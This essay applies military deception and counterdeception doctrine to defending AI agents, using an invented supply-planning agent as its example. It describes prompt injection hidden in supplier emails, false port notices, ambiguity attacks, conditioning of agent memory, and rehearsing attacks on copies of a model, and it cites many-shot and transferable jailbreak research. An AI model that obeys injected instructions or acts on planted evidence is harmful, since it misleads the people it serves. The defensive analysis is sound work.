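# Using military and intelligence counter-deception doctrine to defend AI agents

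## Background: deception, counterdeception and AI agents

Military deception deliberately misleads an adversary's decision makers so that they act, or fail to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Counterdeception negates such deception, reduces its effects or gains something from it. Armed forces and intelligence services have long practised both, and they record what they have learned as doctrine, the official guidance that staffs follow when they plan. They write doctrine on the assumption that the deceived party is a person, usually a commander or a commander's adviser.

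AI agents now do some of the reading that intelligence officers used to do. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by reading content and using tools such as search, email or code. An adversary may have written some of that content to mislead the agent. People defending the agent then face a problem much like the intelligence officer's, but it is an open question how much counter-deception doctrine applies when the target is not a person.

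### How outside content reaches an agent

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop inside an ordinary program. The program starts with the operator's standing instructions and adds the user's request. The model continues that text, and the continuation may be a request to use a tool, such as one that fetches a web page. The program fetches the page and adds its contents to the end of the text. The model continues from the longer text, perhaps by asking to fetch another page or send an email, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

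An AI agent's model receives the operator's instructions and the text of a stranger's web page in one stream. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than a web page's. But this training can fail, and nothing in the agent's basic loop stops the model from treating a sentence on the web page as an order.

In a hypothetical case, a military logistics office runs a supply-planning agent that reads emails from suppliers, a web page where a port authority posts closures and delays, and a feed that tracks ship positions. The agent can message the office's staff and reroute shipments. A ship is carrying spare parts that a unit needs within the week, and an adversary wants that shipment held back. The adversary has no access to the ship or the office's computers, but it can write things that the agent will read.

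The adversary could send an email that looks like the supplier's usual delivery notice, with a line near the bottom telling the agent to send the ship to a different port and inform nobody. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, meaning adversarial content containing instructions that the agent obeys as if its user or operator had given them. The adversary could instead alter the port authority's page to show the berth as closed for repairs until the following week. The agent reads the notice and holds the shipment, as a careful planner would. This is false evidence, meaning adversarial content that misleads the agent about the facts without giving it instructions.

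The distinction matters because preventing all prompt injection would not stop false evidence from misleading an agent. An agent that never followed instructions in emails or web pages would still hold the shipment if the port's page falsely reported a closure, because it reads that page for facts. *AgentLSD* (2026), a framework for testing agents that do computer-security work, treats misleading material in an agent's environment as a distinct threat, which it calls adversarial task contamination. Its tests add deceptions to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player searches for a hidden string. The underlying task stays the same, so a drop in success or a rise in effort points to the deception.

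### Military deception and its neighbours

Several military terms sit close to one another here, and writers on AI security do not always keep them apart.

Military deception aims to influence an enemy's decisions. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls a night in January 2025 in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, where the first task was to make a fake radio call. The people in the post knew that Russian forces were listening. Such a call is meant to make someone on the other side act or refrain from acting, for example by leaving a shipment in port. Army doctrine on tactical deception, as reported in ClearanceJobs' *Military deception much more than the fog of war* (2019), covers both enemy "actions or inactions" that harm the enemy and help the commander.

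An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. The audience is often a whole public, and the operation may not aim to produce any single decision. Reuters reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made vaccines in the Philippines at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) adds that a Defense Department spokesperson did not deny it.

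Operations security protects true information about one's own plans and forces that an adversary could use. A unit that keeps a convoy's departure date out of ordinary email is practising it without deceiving anyone. Deception can also support operations security, and the U.S. Army's manual has a separate category for this, in which a force conveys or denies selected information to a foreign intelligence service. The Army's *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* lists this category beside military deception and tactical deception, with different authorities for each.

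Counterdeception is how the target of a deception responds to it. If the Russian listeners at Pokrovsk had recognised the call as a fake, they could have ignored it. They could also have pretended to believe it, so that the Ukrainians kept spending time and radio traffic on a trick that no longer worked. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2006 joint doctrine (FAS, 2006) describes both responses. The doctrine divides counterdeception into a defensive and an offensive branch, and the offensive branch consists of encouraging the adversary to continue a deception that one has already detected.

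Cognitive security, the broadest of these terms, is the protection of perception, judgment and decision-making against deliberate manipulation, from battlefield tricks to long social media campaigns. Canyon's *A Framework for Understanding Cognitive Security as Strategic Terrain* describes a hypothetical collision between two vessels in the South China Sea. Eight minutes later, a deepfake video appears in which an American liaison officer orders aggressive manoeuvres before the impact. Forensic analysts need three hours to show that the video is fake, and allied governments need four to six hours to establish what happened. Cognitive security here would include a verified communication line between the allies, set up and practised beforehand, so that someone could ask the officer about the video.

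Most of these terms apply to the supply-planning case. The false closure notice is a deception, and the staff practice counterdeception if they compare the notice with the movements of other ships at the port. Keeping secret which web page the agent relies on is operations security.

### How far official doctrine goes

US doctrine explains in detail how to deceive. The 2017 revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the military deception manual for all the services, makes clear that the deception target may be a decision maker outside the military. It also traces how information reaches that person through a conduit, or channel. The Army's *FM 3-13.4* (2019) gives planners techniques for planning, carrying out and assessing deceptions, on the view that the principles stay constant even as the means change over generations. The Marine Corps published its own new doctrine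 in 2024.

Doctrine gives less guidance on avoiding deception than on carrying it out. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *JP 3-13.4* assigns counterdeception the role of protecting friendly command and control systems as well as decision makers. These systems are the staff, networks and procedures through which a commander directs a force, so the decision maker is still the human commander, not a machine.

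Davitch (2026), an Air Force colonel who teaches at the National Defense University, makes the complaint more strongly in *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, published in September in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. The article finds that terms such as "information warfare" and "cognitive warfare" have become common while the defensive side "remains doctrinally undefined". Its evidence comes mainly from two joint publications. JP 3-0, on campaigns and operations, treats information largely as a means of shaping outside audiences, and defence chiefly as a matter of cyber security. JP 3-04, on information, discusses how emotion and bias filter perception, but only in a short sidebar, and it has no procedures for protecting troops against hostile influence. Joint doctrine also has a general function called protection, but defines it mostly in physical terms.

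The deception manuals have included the word counterdeception for two decades, so "undefined" is a little strong. But Davitch finds no drill that an ordinary staff could carry out, and a word in a specialist manual doesn't provide one.

Davitch's proposal begins with a definition. Defensive cognitive warfare is the protection of friendly forces from an adversary's attempts to "distort perception, disorient judgment, and degrade decisionmaking". The three nouns form what Davitch calls the cognitive chain:

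- **Perception** is the first sensing of information from one's surroundings. Davitch's example is a Russian foreign ministry tweet of March 2022, which falsely claimed that Ukraine was destroying the evidence of a secret bioweapons programme with American funding. The picture stuck even with people who then heard the denial.
- **Judgment** is the deliberate weighing of evidence. An adversary might flood an operations centre with true, false and irrelevant reports, and bury among them one false item that confirms what the commander already suspected.
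- **Decisionmaking** is the choice of a course of action. Time pressure and conflicting inputs can paralyse it or push a leader into something rash.

An error at one link passes to the next, so a staff may reason correctly from false information and still reach the wrong decision. In the same way, the supply-planning agent may weigh its information soundly and choose sensibly, but the shipment stays in port because the closure notice was false.

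Prompt injection fits the chain less well. The email that orders a diversion acts more or less directly on the agent's decision, and need not give it any false belief about the port, the ship or the weather. People receive forged orders too, and the test that Davitch proposes for units under deception includes deepfake ones. But a person who gets a strange order usually has some sense of who is entitled to give it. In an agent, that sense depends on training and on how the developer has arranged the text. Some of Davitch's remedies, such as scheduling staff to keep their workload manageable, are also of little use to a machine. Looking for evidence against what one already believes is more promising.

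Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) agree that the vocabulary is unsettled. In *Cognitive Warfare*, they call their subject "inconsistently defined" and note that the 2026 defence authorization act, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, orders the department to propose a definition. Their framework follows Air Force colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which overlaps heavily with Davitch's chain and adds the action itself. They also separate effects that appear within minutes or days from those that build up over weeks or years, as a target slowly changes its mind about whom to trust. Such slow effects could matter for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, but not for one that starts every task with no record of earlier ones.

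All of this is about human minds. Rushing and colleagues adopt a definition in which cognitive attacks are "operations that target human minds", with technology as a means of delivery. In Canyon, AI is a tool for producing fake video, and the targets are leaders, allied governments and publics. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a military monograph, argues more broadly that AI spreads cognition over a network of people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and that the whole network should be judged by how well it fits its surroundings. On that view, a deceived model is a fault in the force's thinking even if no officer is deceived.

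Most writing that treats the machine itself as the target is recent and unofficial. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on a West Point site, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data on which adversaries train their military AI. That attack happens before a model is deployed, whereas the port's web page misleads an agent already in use. Computer scientists have also started to borrow the cognitive vocabulary. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, groups prompt injection, "cognitive hijacking" and the corruption of an agent's memory as threats to its "cognitive integrity", and discusses "cognitive firewalls" that would monitor the agent's reasoning. The shared vocabulary hints that methods that help human analysts might also help models, but it is not evidence that they will.

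### Armed forces as users of agents

The supply-planning agent is invented, but it is close to reality. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, opened a platform named GenAI.mil, with plans to reach more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform began with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added at the end of August, and that the department wants to use ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. According to a senior official, more than 2 million people used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

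Much of this is chat, but staff can also build their own agents. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a piece sponsored by Google, reports that they built over 40,000 in the first week after Google's agent-building tool launched on the platform, and more than half a million since. Google sells the tool, so the count deserves some caution. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US armed forces, expects agents to take over time-consuming manual procedures.

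Agents are also moving closer to combat. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. That safeguard covers the last link of Davitch's chain, but if an agent draws its options from corrupted reports, a commander who chooses among them is still relying on the agent's distorted perception. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) also quotes an intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents, that tracking how each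 one performs is a major challenge, and that governing them all will be nearly impossible.

Officials who discuss AI and deception mostly describe people as the victims. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A counter-intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* said that AI "has made deception scalable" and that every source would become increasingly suspect. But Bradley also said that the government was working to protect its data sets and systems against "agentic AI attacks". In such attacks, the adversary's AI targets the data, and other machines may read the result before any person does.

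Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that AI decision support's dependence on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American tool of this kind, drew on 179 separate data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and the number has grown since. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision support, for purposes that include logistics.

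*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) proposes extending Maven to ammunition resupply for artillery units, the closest real counterpart to the invented agent. Planners now forecast what the guns will need, collect reports of what each unit has left, draft an order, and work out how to move the ammunition. They do much of this by voice, email and spreadsheet. The unit reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate even when no adversary has tampered with them. Under the proposal, software would use live data to keep a draft order up to date, and a commander would decide when to send it.

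Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want narrow roles for language models in such a system, and they warn against one large agent that "does it all". The supply-planning agent, which reads the open web and can reroute a ship, has more freedom than they would give it. They also list two other risks: poisoned data and officers checking less. Officers learn, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they receive, but they may stop if they assume that the software "already cross-checks everything", and then nobody in the logistics office would telephone the port to check.

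## Working out what the adversary wants the agent to do

Almost any sentence the supply-planning agent reads could be false, and nobody can check them all. Military deception planners start from the action they want the enemy to take and work back to what the enemy must see. A defender can work backward in the same way by listing what the agent can do, then asking which of those actions an adversary would want and what the agent would have to read before it took them.

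### The planner's steps

FM 3-13.4, the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), breaks the enemy's response into three stages, "see, think, do". The enemy sees an indicator, interprets it, and does something as a result. Planners work through the stages in reverse, deciding first what the enemy should do, then what he would have to believe, and then what they must show him or hide from him. This order guards against a deception that the enemy believes but ignores. The Army's rules require a plan to produce a decision to act or not to act, rather than only a belief.

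The table gives the main steps, with the entries that an adversary might write for the supply-planning agent.

| Step | What the planner writes down | The adversary's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The advantage for the deceiver's own side | The enemy unit goes without its spare parts this week |
| Objective | What the target is to do or not do, and when | The agent holds the shipment until the following week |
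| Target | The decision maker with the authority to do it | The agent, because it can redirect shipments itself |
| Desired perception | What the target must believe | The berth is closed for repairs, and waiting is quicker than diverting |
| Observables | What the target must detect in order to believe it | A closure notice on the port authority's page, and an email in the supplier's name that mentions the repairs |
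| Story | The whole false picture, written as if it were the target's own intelligence estimate | "The port has closed the berth until Tuesday. The supplier confirms this. A diversion would take longer, so the shipment should wait." |
| Feedback | Signs of how the target is responding | The ship's position in a public tracking feed, and any reply to the email |
| Termination | How to stop without revealing the method | The page returns to normal on Tuesday |

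A deception's goal is easy to confuse with its objective. In the Army's example, the goal is a decisive advantage for an attack along a route called Axis Montana. The objective is for the enemy to keep its armoured reserve where it cannot affect that attack for the first 36 hours. The objective gives a defender something definite to look for because it specifies an enemy action and a time limit.

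The Army defines the target of a deception as the person with the authority to decide. Enemy sensors and intelligence staff are normally only channels to that person. Whether the agent is a target or a channel therefore depends on what the office lets it do. If it can hold a ship on its own, it is the target. If an officer must approve the delay, the officer is the target, and the adversary needs the agent only to pass on the closure in a convincing form. The office can sort the agent's permissions by whether they make it a target or a channel.

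Planners seldom rely on one observable. They work out what else the enemy would expect to see if the story were true, and supply some of it. They also look for competing observables, which are true facts that contradict the story. They can hide these facts, disable the channel that would carry them, or accept the risk. For the false closure, a competing observable would be another ship unloading at the berth. The agent could check for each competing observable, and the adversary has reason to interfere with that check. Planners also commonly use official paperwork. The Army lists port-call and flight-planning requests among its "administrative means" of deception because an enemy can usually see some of them.

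The Joint Chiefs of Staff measure each stage differently. For "see", planners ask whether they showed the indicator and whether it reached the target. For "think" and "do", they ask what the target concluded and whether that conclusion is leading to the action the planners want. A defender who suspects a deception can answer the same questions by checking the agent's logs for whether it fetched the page, what it wrote about the berth afterwards, and what it then did with the ship.

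The defender's list should also include failures to act. An agent that fails to warn the staff about a real delay may do as much harm as one that diverts a ship, and its silence leaves no odd message for anyone to notice. The list should cover prompt injection as well, although it largely skips the "think" stage. Comparing sources would do little against a forged email that orders a diversion, but a defender who starts from "do" will still have marked diversion as an action an adversary might want.

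The method works less well for a defender, who has to guess the objective from many candidates, than for a deception planner, who already knows it. The Army warns its planners against mirror imaging, which means assuming that other people see the world the way you do. A logistics office could make the same mistake by guarding its most expensive cargo when the adversary wants a box of cheap gaskets.

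### Certainty and doubt

Deception can reduce the target's doubt or add to it. Ambiguity-decreasing deception exploits what the target already believes and leaves him, in the Army's phrase, "especially certain and very wrong". It tends to work on strong-minded decision makers who accept risk. It is the harder kind to plan because the deceiver must know a lot about how the target collects and judges information. Ambiguity-increasing deception offers several plausible accounts at once, so that the target delays, freezes or spreads his forces. The Army recommends it against indecisive or risk-averse people.

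The false closure notice is meant to make the agent certain, but an adversary who only wants delay could create doubt instead. Suppose the port's page shows the berth as closed, an email in the supplier's name describes it as open, and a third message mentions a customs inspection. If the operator's standing instructions are to wait whenever sources conflict, the shipment stays in port without the agent having to believe anything false. This kind of deception is designed to work on cautious commanders, and the instruction makes the agent behave like one.

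An office should therefore decide in advance what happens to an urgent shipment while the agent is unsure. Having the agent ask a person to telephone the port within the hour is safer than having it hold the shipment. Extra effort, which AgentLSD also measures, can do harm too, because an agent that reads forty contradictory notices before reaching the right answer may still delay the shipment by days.

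### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists approached the same problem through mathematics. The mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre described reflexive control as a process in which one enemy passes to another the grounds for a decision. The opponent still makes the decision, but from premises his enemy has chosen. The standard English account is Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004).

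The theory describes pictures nested inside other pictures. It starts with the port itself and the agent's picture of it. The adversary has its own picture of the port and a picture of the agent's picture, which includes what the agent expects a port notice to look like. A wary operator may in turn have a picture of what the adversary thinks the agent believes. Lefebvre wrote these structures in symbols. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, compares the notation to Boolean algebra, with images of the self, the other and the situation as its elements.

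Colonel S. Leonenko, whose articles Thomas summarises, counted the layers as a "degree of reflex":

- Side A has degree 0 if it acts without regard to what side B will do.
- A has degree 1 if it models B but assumes that B takes no account of A.
- A has degree 2 if B has degree 1 and A allows for that.

A side of degree *n* + 1 models an opponent of degree *n*. An agent that takes the port's page as fact has degree 0, so an adversary of degree 1 can deceive it with a false notice. An operator might then raise the agent to degree 2 by telling it that people may forge notices to make it wait. An adversary of degree 3 could exploit that suspicion. When the berth really does close, he sends an obviously forged email about the closure, and the agent dismisses the news and dispatches the ship.

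The theory's claim that the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning seems too simple. A side that reasons two layers above an opponent who isn't reasoning about it at all will prepare for moves the opponent won't make. The useful degree is one more than the opponent's, but neither side knows the other's degree for sure.

Major General M. D. Ionov sorted the methods of controlling an enemy into four groups. Power pressure covers threats, ultimatums and shows of force. False information covers mock installations, concealed strength and documents lost on purpose. The other two groups target the enemy's decision process. A commander can disturb the enemy's "decision-making algorithm", for instance by publishing a distorted doctrine, or change the time available so that the enemy decides in haste. These last two groups carry over to agents fairly well. A forged "revised routing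 policy" in a shared folder could affect every later shipment. A false note that the port stops taking bookings at noon could make the agent skip its checks.

One of Thomas's cases comes from Moscow in October 1993, when members of parliament were occupying the White House, the parliament building, and refusing to leave. The police let a crowd of the occupiers' supporters overrun one of their communication posts. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency, in which two senior officers seemed to discuss storming the building. One kept repeating that "the Chechen" must be caught, and killed if necessary. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of the parliament, was a Chechen. Within minutes he and Alexander Rutskoi, the other leader, came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station, which gave President Yeltsin grounds to act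 against them.

In planner's terms, the objective was to get the two leaders to call for the crowd to move, and the desired perception was that an assault was imminent. The story may be too neat. Thomas heard it from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, writes that the military "reputedly" did this, and adds that it went against Yeltsin's explicit orders. The leaders may have had other reasons for sending the crowd to Ostankino.

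During the Cold War, Soviet authorities paraded fake intercontinental missiles in front of foreign attachés, who they knew would report every detail. They also prepared further disinformation so that Western services investigating the missiles would find evidence that they were real. A defender who has the agent check the port's notice against a second source should likewise expect an able adversary to have anticipated that check.

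### A working doctrine or an overused label

Western writers disagree about how much Russian forces use any of this. Thomas says the Russians use reflexive control in war and in politics. A NATO Defense College paper describes "renewed" Russian military thinking as a combination of reflexive control and the Soviet theory of deep operations. *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought* (Yüksel, 2023) includes reflexive control among five fundamental concepts, but only for the years after 1990. Its evidence includes 43 articles from the leading Russian military journal, but Yüksel chose them because they discuss or use the concepts under study, so they cannot show how prominent reflexive control is in Russian military writing as a whole.

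Saíz Lasheras takes the opposite view in a polemical and strongly political article, arguing that Western analysts have lumped reflexive control together with "hybrid war" and with a "Gerasimov doctrine" whose inventor has since admitted that it does not exist. Russian debates on hybrid war don't mention reflexive control. Russian specialists discuss it alongside game theory and control theory, for narrow, well-defined decisions, and some of them find it too abstract for military use. Two Finnish researchers have suggested that this omission might itself be a deception. Saíz Lasheras invokes Occam's razor in reply, and repeats an older remark that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers just to mislead Americans.

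According to the British researcher Keir Giles, cited by Kamphuis (2018), "reflexive control" is no longer a current phrase in Russian sources, and "perception management", apparently taken from Western writing, has partly replaced it. In *Russian reflexive control*, a study for Canada's defence research agency, Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) warn that it is easy to overestimate how well such campaigns succeed. In a passage that Saíz Lasheras quotes, they call the operations fragile and fairly easy to counter once the target has identified them.

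The sceptics have the stronger case on evidence. Some Russians regard the American Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme, as reflexive control because it drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. If that counts as reflexive control, along with the staged radio conversation and the parade missiles, then almost any success against an opponent will count. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* credits Russia with persuading Western leaders to stay on the sidelines in Ukraine, but adds that they mostly wanted to stay there anyway, which makes it hard to tell what the persuasion achieved.

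A defender who doubts the doctrine can still use the nested pictures. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, reviews the competing interpretations and values the idea mainly because it could help structure the analysis of strategic behaviour. It can help structure that analysis for an agent even without proof that Russian military staff plan this way.

### The maxims and the language model

The U.S. Army also gives its planners a set of maxims, several of which are claims about how people think. The maxims are illustrated with famous cases, which can give a distorted view of the past. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. The maxims are best treated as hypotheses, especially when applied to a machine.

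**Magruder's principle** is that maintaining a target's existing belief is generally easier than changing it. John Magruder, a general in the American Civil War, slowed George McClellan's advance on Richmond by encouraging McClellan's overestimate of the force he faced. In 1944 the Allies learned that Hitler and his advisers expected an invasion near Calais, and they based the cover plan for Normandy on that expectation.

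A language model also has something like prior beliefs, which come from its training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) asked models factual questions, then showed them passages that contradicted their answers. Models that saw only a coherent contradicting passage often gave up their own answer. When they saw passages on both sides, they tended to favour the side that matched their original answer. So Magruder's principle seems to hold for models when the evidence is mixed, and to fail when the adversary controls all of it. The study tested 2023 models on general-knowledge questions, and current agents may behave differently.

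Training data can't show whether a particular berth is open this week, so a model has little basis for rejecting a false closure notice. The notice is also plausible, because ports often close berths for repairs. A model would be more likely to reject a notice about a volcano in Rotterdam, which conflicts with its training data.

**Small samples.** People generalise from a few observations, so a deceiver may not need many observables. An agent is at least as exposed, partly because developers want it to finish quickly and cheaply, and it may stop searching once one page has answered its question. An operator can require a second source for any decision that delays an urgent shipment. This is simpler than retraining a staff officer, although the parade missiles show that it has limits.

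An adversary can condition its target to ignore a warning sign by repeating it. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from Brest while the Germans jammed British radar. The radar operators did not raise the alarm because the Germans had jammed the radar at the same hour every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. Before the 1973 war, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times without attacking, and Israel grew used to the mobilisations.

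An agent with no record of earlier tasks cannot grow used to something over days, because a deployed model's internal parameters normally stay fixed. Repetition within one long input can still change its behaviour, though. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled a model's input with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question they then asked. This is evidence about imitation rather than trust, but it shows that a pattern in the input can weaken trained behaviour.

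An agent that keeps notes is more like the radar operators, because it can be conditioned over time. An adversary who controls the port's page could leave it accurate for months, until the agent's notes describe it as reliable, and then alter it once. The staff can also be conditioned. If adversarial content makes the agent raise 23 false alarms, they may not read the next one.

People tend to doubt important information that comes too easily and to believe information they had to work for. According to the Army, a German aircraft carrying secret attack plans made a forced landing in Belgium early in the Second World War. The passengers tried to burn the plans but failed, and the Belgians got hold of them. The plans were real, but the Belgians thought they were a trick because they didn't believe the Germans could be so careless.

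An agent spends about the same effort on an unsolicited email as on a page it found by searching, so it may not become suspicious when a document is easy to get. A designer could tell the agent to distrust anything unsolicited, but many true delay notices are unsolicited, so this would risk the Belgian mistake. The other half of the maxim is worth testing. One group of agents would read a plain statement that the berth is closed, and another would have to infer it from a crane-repair tender, a tide table and a staff notice. If the second group held the shipment more often, that would suggest that models share the human preference for conclusions they have worked out themselves.

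### Machines as the deceived party

Military writers considered machine targets well before language models existed. Thomas describes reflexive control as applying to computers that make decisions as well as to human minds. Leonenko, writing in 1995, thought that computers can help an opponent see through a trick because they process data quickly, but might also make the trick easier because they lack human intuition. He also wanted Russian forces to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems, which he called "impassive" because they do not perceive what a person reacts to.

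Thomas distinguishes the sensors that gather information from the human brain that makes sense of it. In Kosovo, Yugoslav forces deceived NATO's sensors, and NATO fired at decoys. In this model, a deceived machine passes its error to a person. But an agent with the power to redirect a ship both gathers and interprets the information, and may not pass it to anyone.

US doctrine already covers machines deceiving other machines, under electromagnetic deception. The U.S. Army includes misleading signals meant for enemy weapons that depend on such signals, as well as those meant for the enemy himself. In imitative deception, a force transmits imitations of the enemy's own emissions into enemy systems. One machine can therefore make another respond wrongly without any person being deceived.

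More recent writing, such as the Lieber Institute post on data poisoning, extends the idea to the data an adversary's AI relies on. In Admiral Bradley's "agentic AI attacks", the attacker would also use an agent. That agent could write the port notice, watch the ship's position and revise the notice when the ship moved.

A language model learned from human writing and can respond to an official tone or an urgent deadline. Leonenko's description of a machine that calculates fast and is unaffected by anything that sways a person is therefore a poor fit for it, though fair for a missile's seeker. An adversary can try a story that would deceive a human planner, or something no human reader would notice, such as an instruction in white letters on a white page.

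### Rehearsal, feedback and shared models

Deception planners normally can't test a deception on the target, so they have to infer how the target thinks, as the Allies did with Hitler. The U.S. Army has them collect what they can about an enemy commander's background, relationships, biases and past behaviour, and then try to reproduce his thinking. Every assumption in that profile adds risk. An adversary who wants to deceive an AI agent can often test the deception on the same model the agent runs on. The public can use versions of the models on GenAI.mil, and other agents run on models that anyone can download. The adversary can build a mock logistics office, try fifty versions of the closure notice on the model, and keep the one that most often leaves the ship in port.

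The copy is rarely exact, because the adversary may not know the operator's standing instructions, the agent's tools, the other messages in its inbox or the version of the model. How much this protects the agent depends on how well an attack carries over from one system to another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used openly available models to search for strings of characters that would make a model answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on commercial models whose inner workings the researchers could not see, often on GPT-3.5 but rarely on Claude 2. They were mostly gibberish and overcame a model's refusals without deceiving it about any fact. A believable closure notice depends less on the quirks of one model, so it may well carry over more easily.

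Defenders can rehearse the deception too, and with better materials, since they have the agent's actual instructions and tools. For each action on their list, they can give a test copy of the agent false evidence meant to prompt that action and see whether the agent takes it. Passing this test means little until someone has revised the evidence several times to try to fool the agent.

Deceivers also usually lack feedback. The Allies had it because they were reading German codes, through the source known as Ultra, and could tell that their deception had kept German troops in Norway. An adversary with a copy of the model gets much of his feedback before the operation begins, including any reasoning the copy writes out. The real agent may supply more once the operation is under way. If it answers emails automatically, a reply such as "Noted, we will hold the shipment until Tuesday" confirms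 within seconds that the whole plan is working. An office can prevent this by having a person approve replies to outsiders and by leaving out the reasons for a decision. It can do less to hide the ship's position, which is public.

The Army also describes deception as a process that targets "individual decision makers". An agent is an individual in a weaker sense. The same model may respond differently to the same notice on two occasions, so the adversary needs a story that works often enough, not a perfect one. Many agents also share a model, so a notice that deceives one may deceive many others, even if their instructions and tasks differ.

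When many offices run agents on the same model, the best time to use a good trick may change. The Army advises planners to save their deception assets for high stakes, because an asset may be worthless after one use. Britain controlled the German spies on its territory and waited for the Normandy invasion before using them to deceive Germany. With agents, an adversary could use one rehearsed text against hundreds of offices on the same morning, before any of them had warned the rest. Defenders also benefit from the shared model, because a fix to it can reach every office at once.

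If the logistics office uses a second agent to check the first agent's decisions, both are likely to make the same mistake when they run on the same model and read the same page. A different model would be a better check, provided it also used a source other than the port authority's website.

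## Mapping the channels to the agent and separating orders from information

After listing the actions an adversary might want the agent to take, a defender must find out how the adversary could cause them. For the supply-planning agent, this means tracing every path by which someone outside the office can get text to the model. US deception planners do the same for an enemy commander and call it conduit analysis. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it in enough detail for a defender to borrow most of it.

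### How deceivers map a channel

Planners can begin at either end of a channel. They can start from the deception target and work outward through the people and sources he relies on. Or they can pick something they might show the enemy, such as a column of trucks, and follow the news of it from the sensor that would detect it to the target's desk. They then draw the channel and fill in a worksheet:

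- **Sensor:** what detects the event, where it is, when it works, how reliable it is and how someone could exploit it.
- **Links and nodes:** the means of transmission, and the points the information passes through.
- **Filters:** the nodes that change the information, for example by combining reports or adding an organisation's bias. Some nodes only pass it on.
- **Transmission time:** the average number of hours from sensor to target, with one figure for routine reports and a shorter one for news the target has asked to hear at once.
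- **Monitoring points:** places where the deceiver's own intelligence service can check that the message is on its way.
- **Risk:** what the deceiver could lose by using the channel, including the channel's credibility.

A simple channel has no filter. The Joint Chiefs' example is a television camera whose pictures reach the target's home by cable. A complex channel has at least one filter, such as an intelligence officer who folds a patrol's report into a daily summary. If a message branches off to a second receiver, planners treat the branch as a separate channel with its own delay and filters.

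The worksheet needs one change for a defender, who cares less about the deceiver's risks than about what an adversary would need in order to plant something.

### The worksheet for the supply-planning agent

The entries below are for the invented logistics office, and the delays are rough guesses.

| Channel | Path to the model | Filters | Delay | What an adversary needs | Where the office can look |
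|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port authority's web page | Web server, then the agent's page-fetching tool | Software that turns the page into text | Seconds after a fetch | Access to the site, or to an advert on it | A saved copy of the text the agent received |
| Email | Mail server, then the inbox tool | Spam filter | Seconds to minutes | The agent's address | Mail log |
| Tool results, such as the ship-position feed | Ship's radio, receivers, a data company, the feed | The company's merging and error correction | Minutes | A transmitter that sends false positions | Stored feed, compared with another provider's |
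| Search results | A website, the search engine's index, a ranked list | Ranking and excerpting | Hours to weeks | A page that ranks well for the agent's query | Log of queries and results |
| Stored memory | Something the agent read, its note, a later task | The agent's own summarising | Days to months | One earlier task in which the agent read planted text | The notes, if each has a date and a source |
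| Other agents | Their sources, their model, a message | The other agent's model | Seconds | Any channel into the other agent | Log of messages between agents |
| Training data | Public text, the developer's collection, training | The developer's selection, and training itself | Months to years | Pages that the developer collects | Tests of the finished model |

Nearly all the channels that carry urgent news to the agent are short and pass through no person. A report to a military commander usually passes through several people, which is slow but gives each of them a chance to notice something odd. The supplier's email, by contrast, reaches the model within seconds of arriving.

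Adding a filter does not always make a channel safer. When the agent writes a note for later tasks, it may shorten "the port's page listed the berth as closed" to "the berth was closed". Nobody reading the note can then tell that it is based on a single web page. Stored memory also persists after its source changes. If the adversary restores the port's page on Tuesday, the agent may still have a note that this port closes berths without warning.

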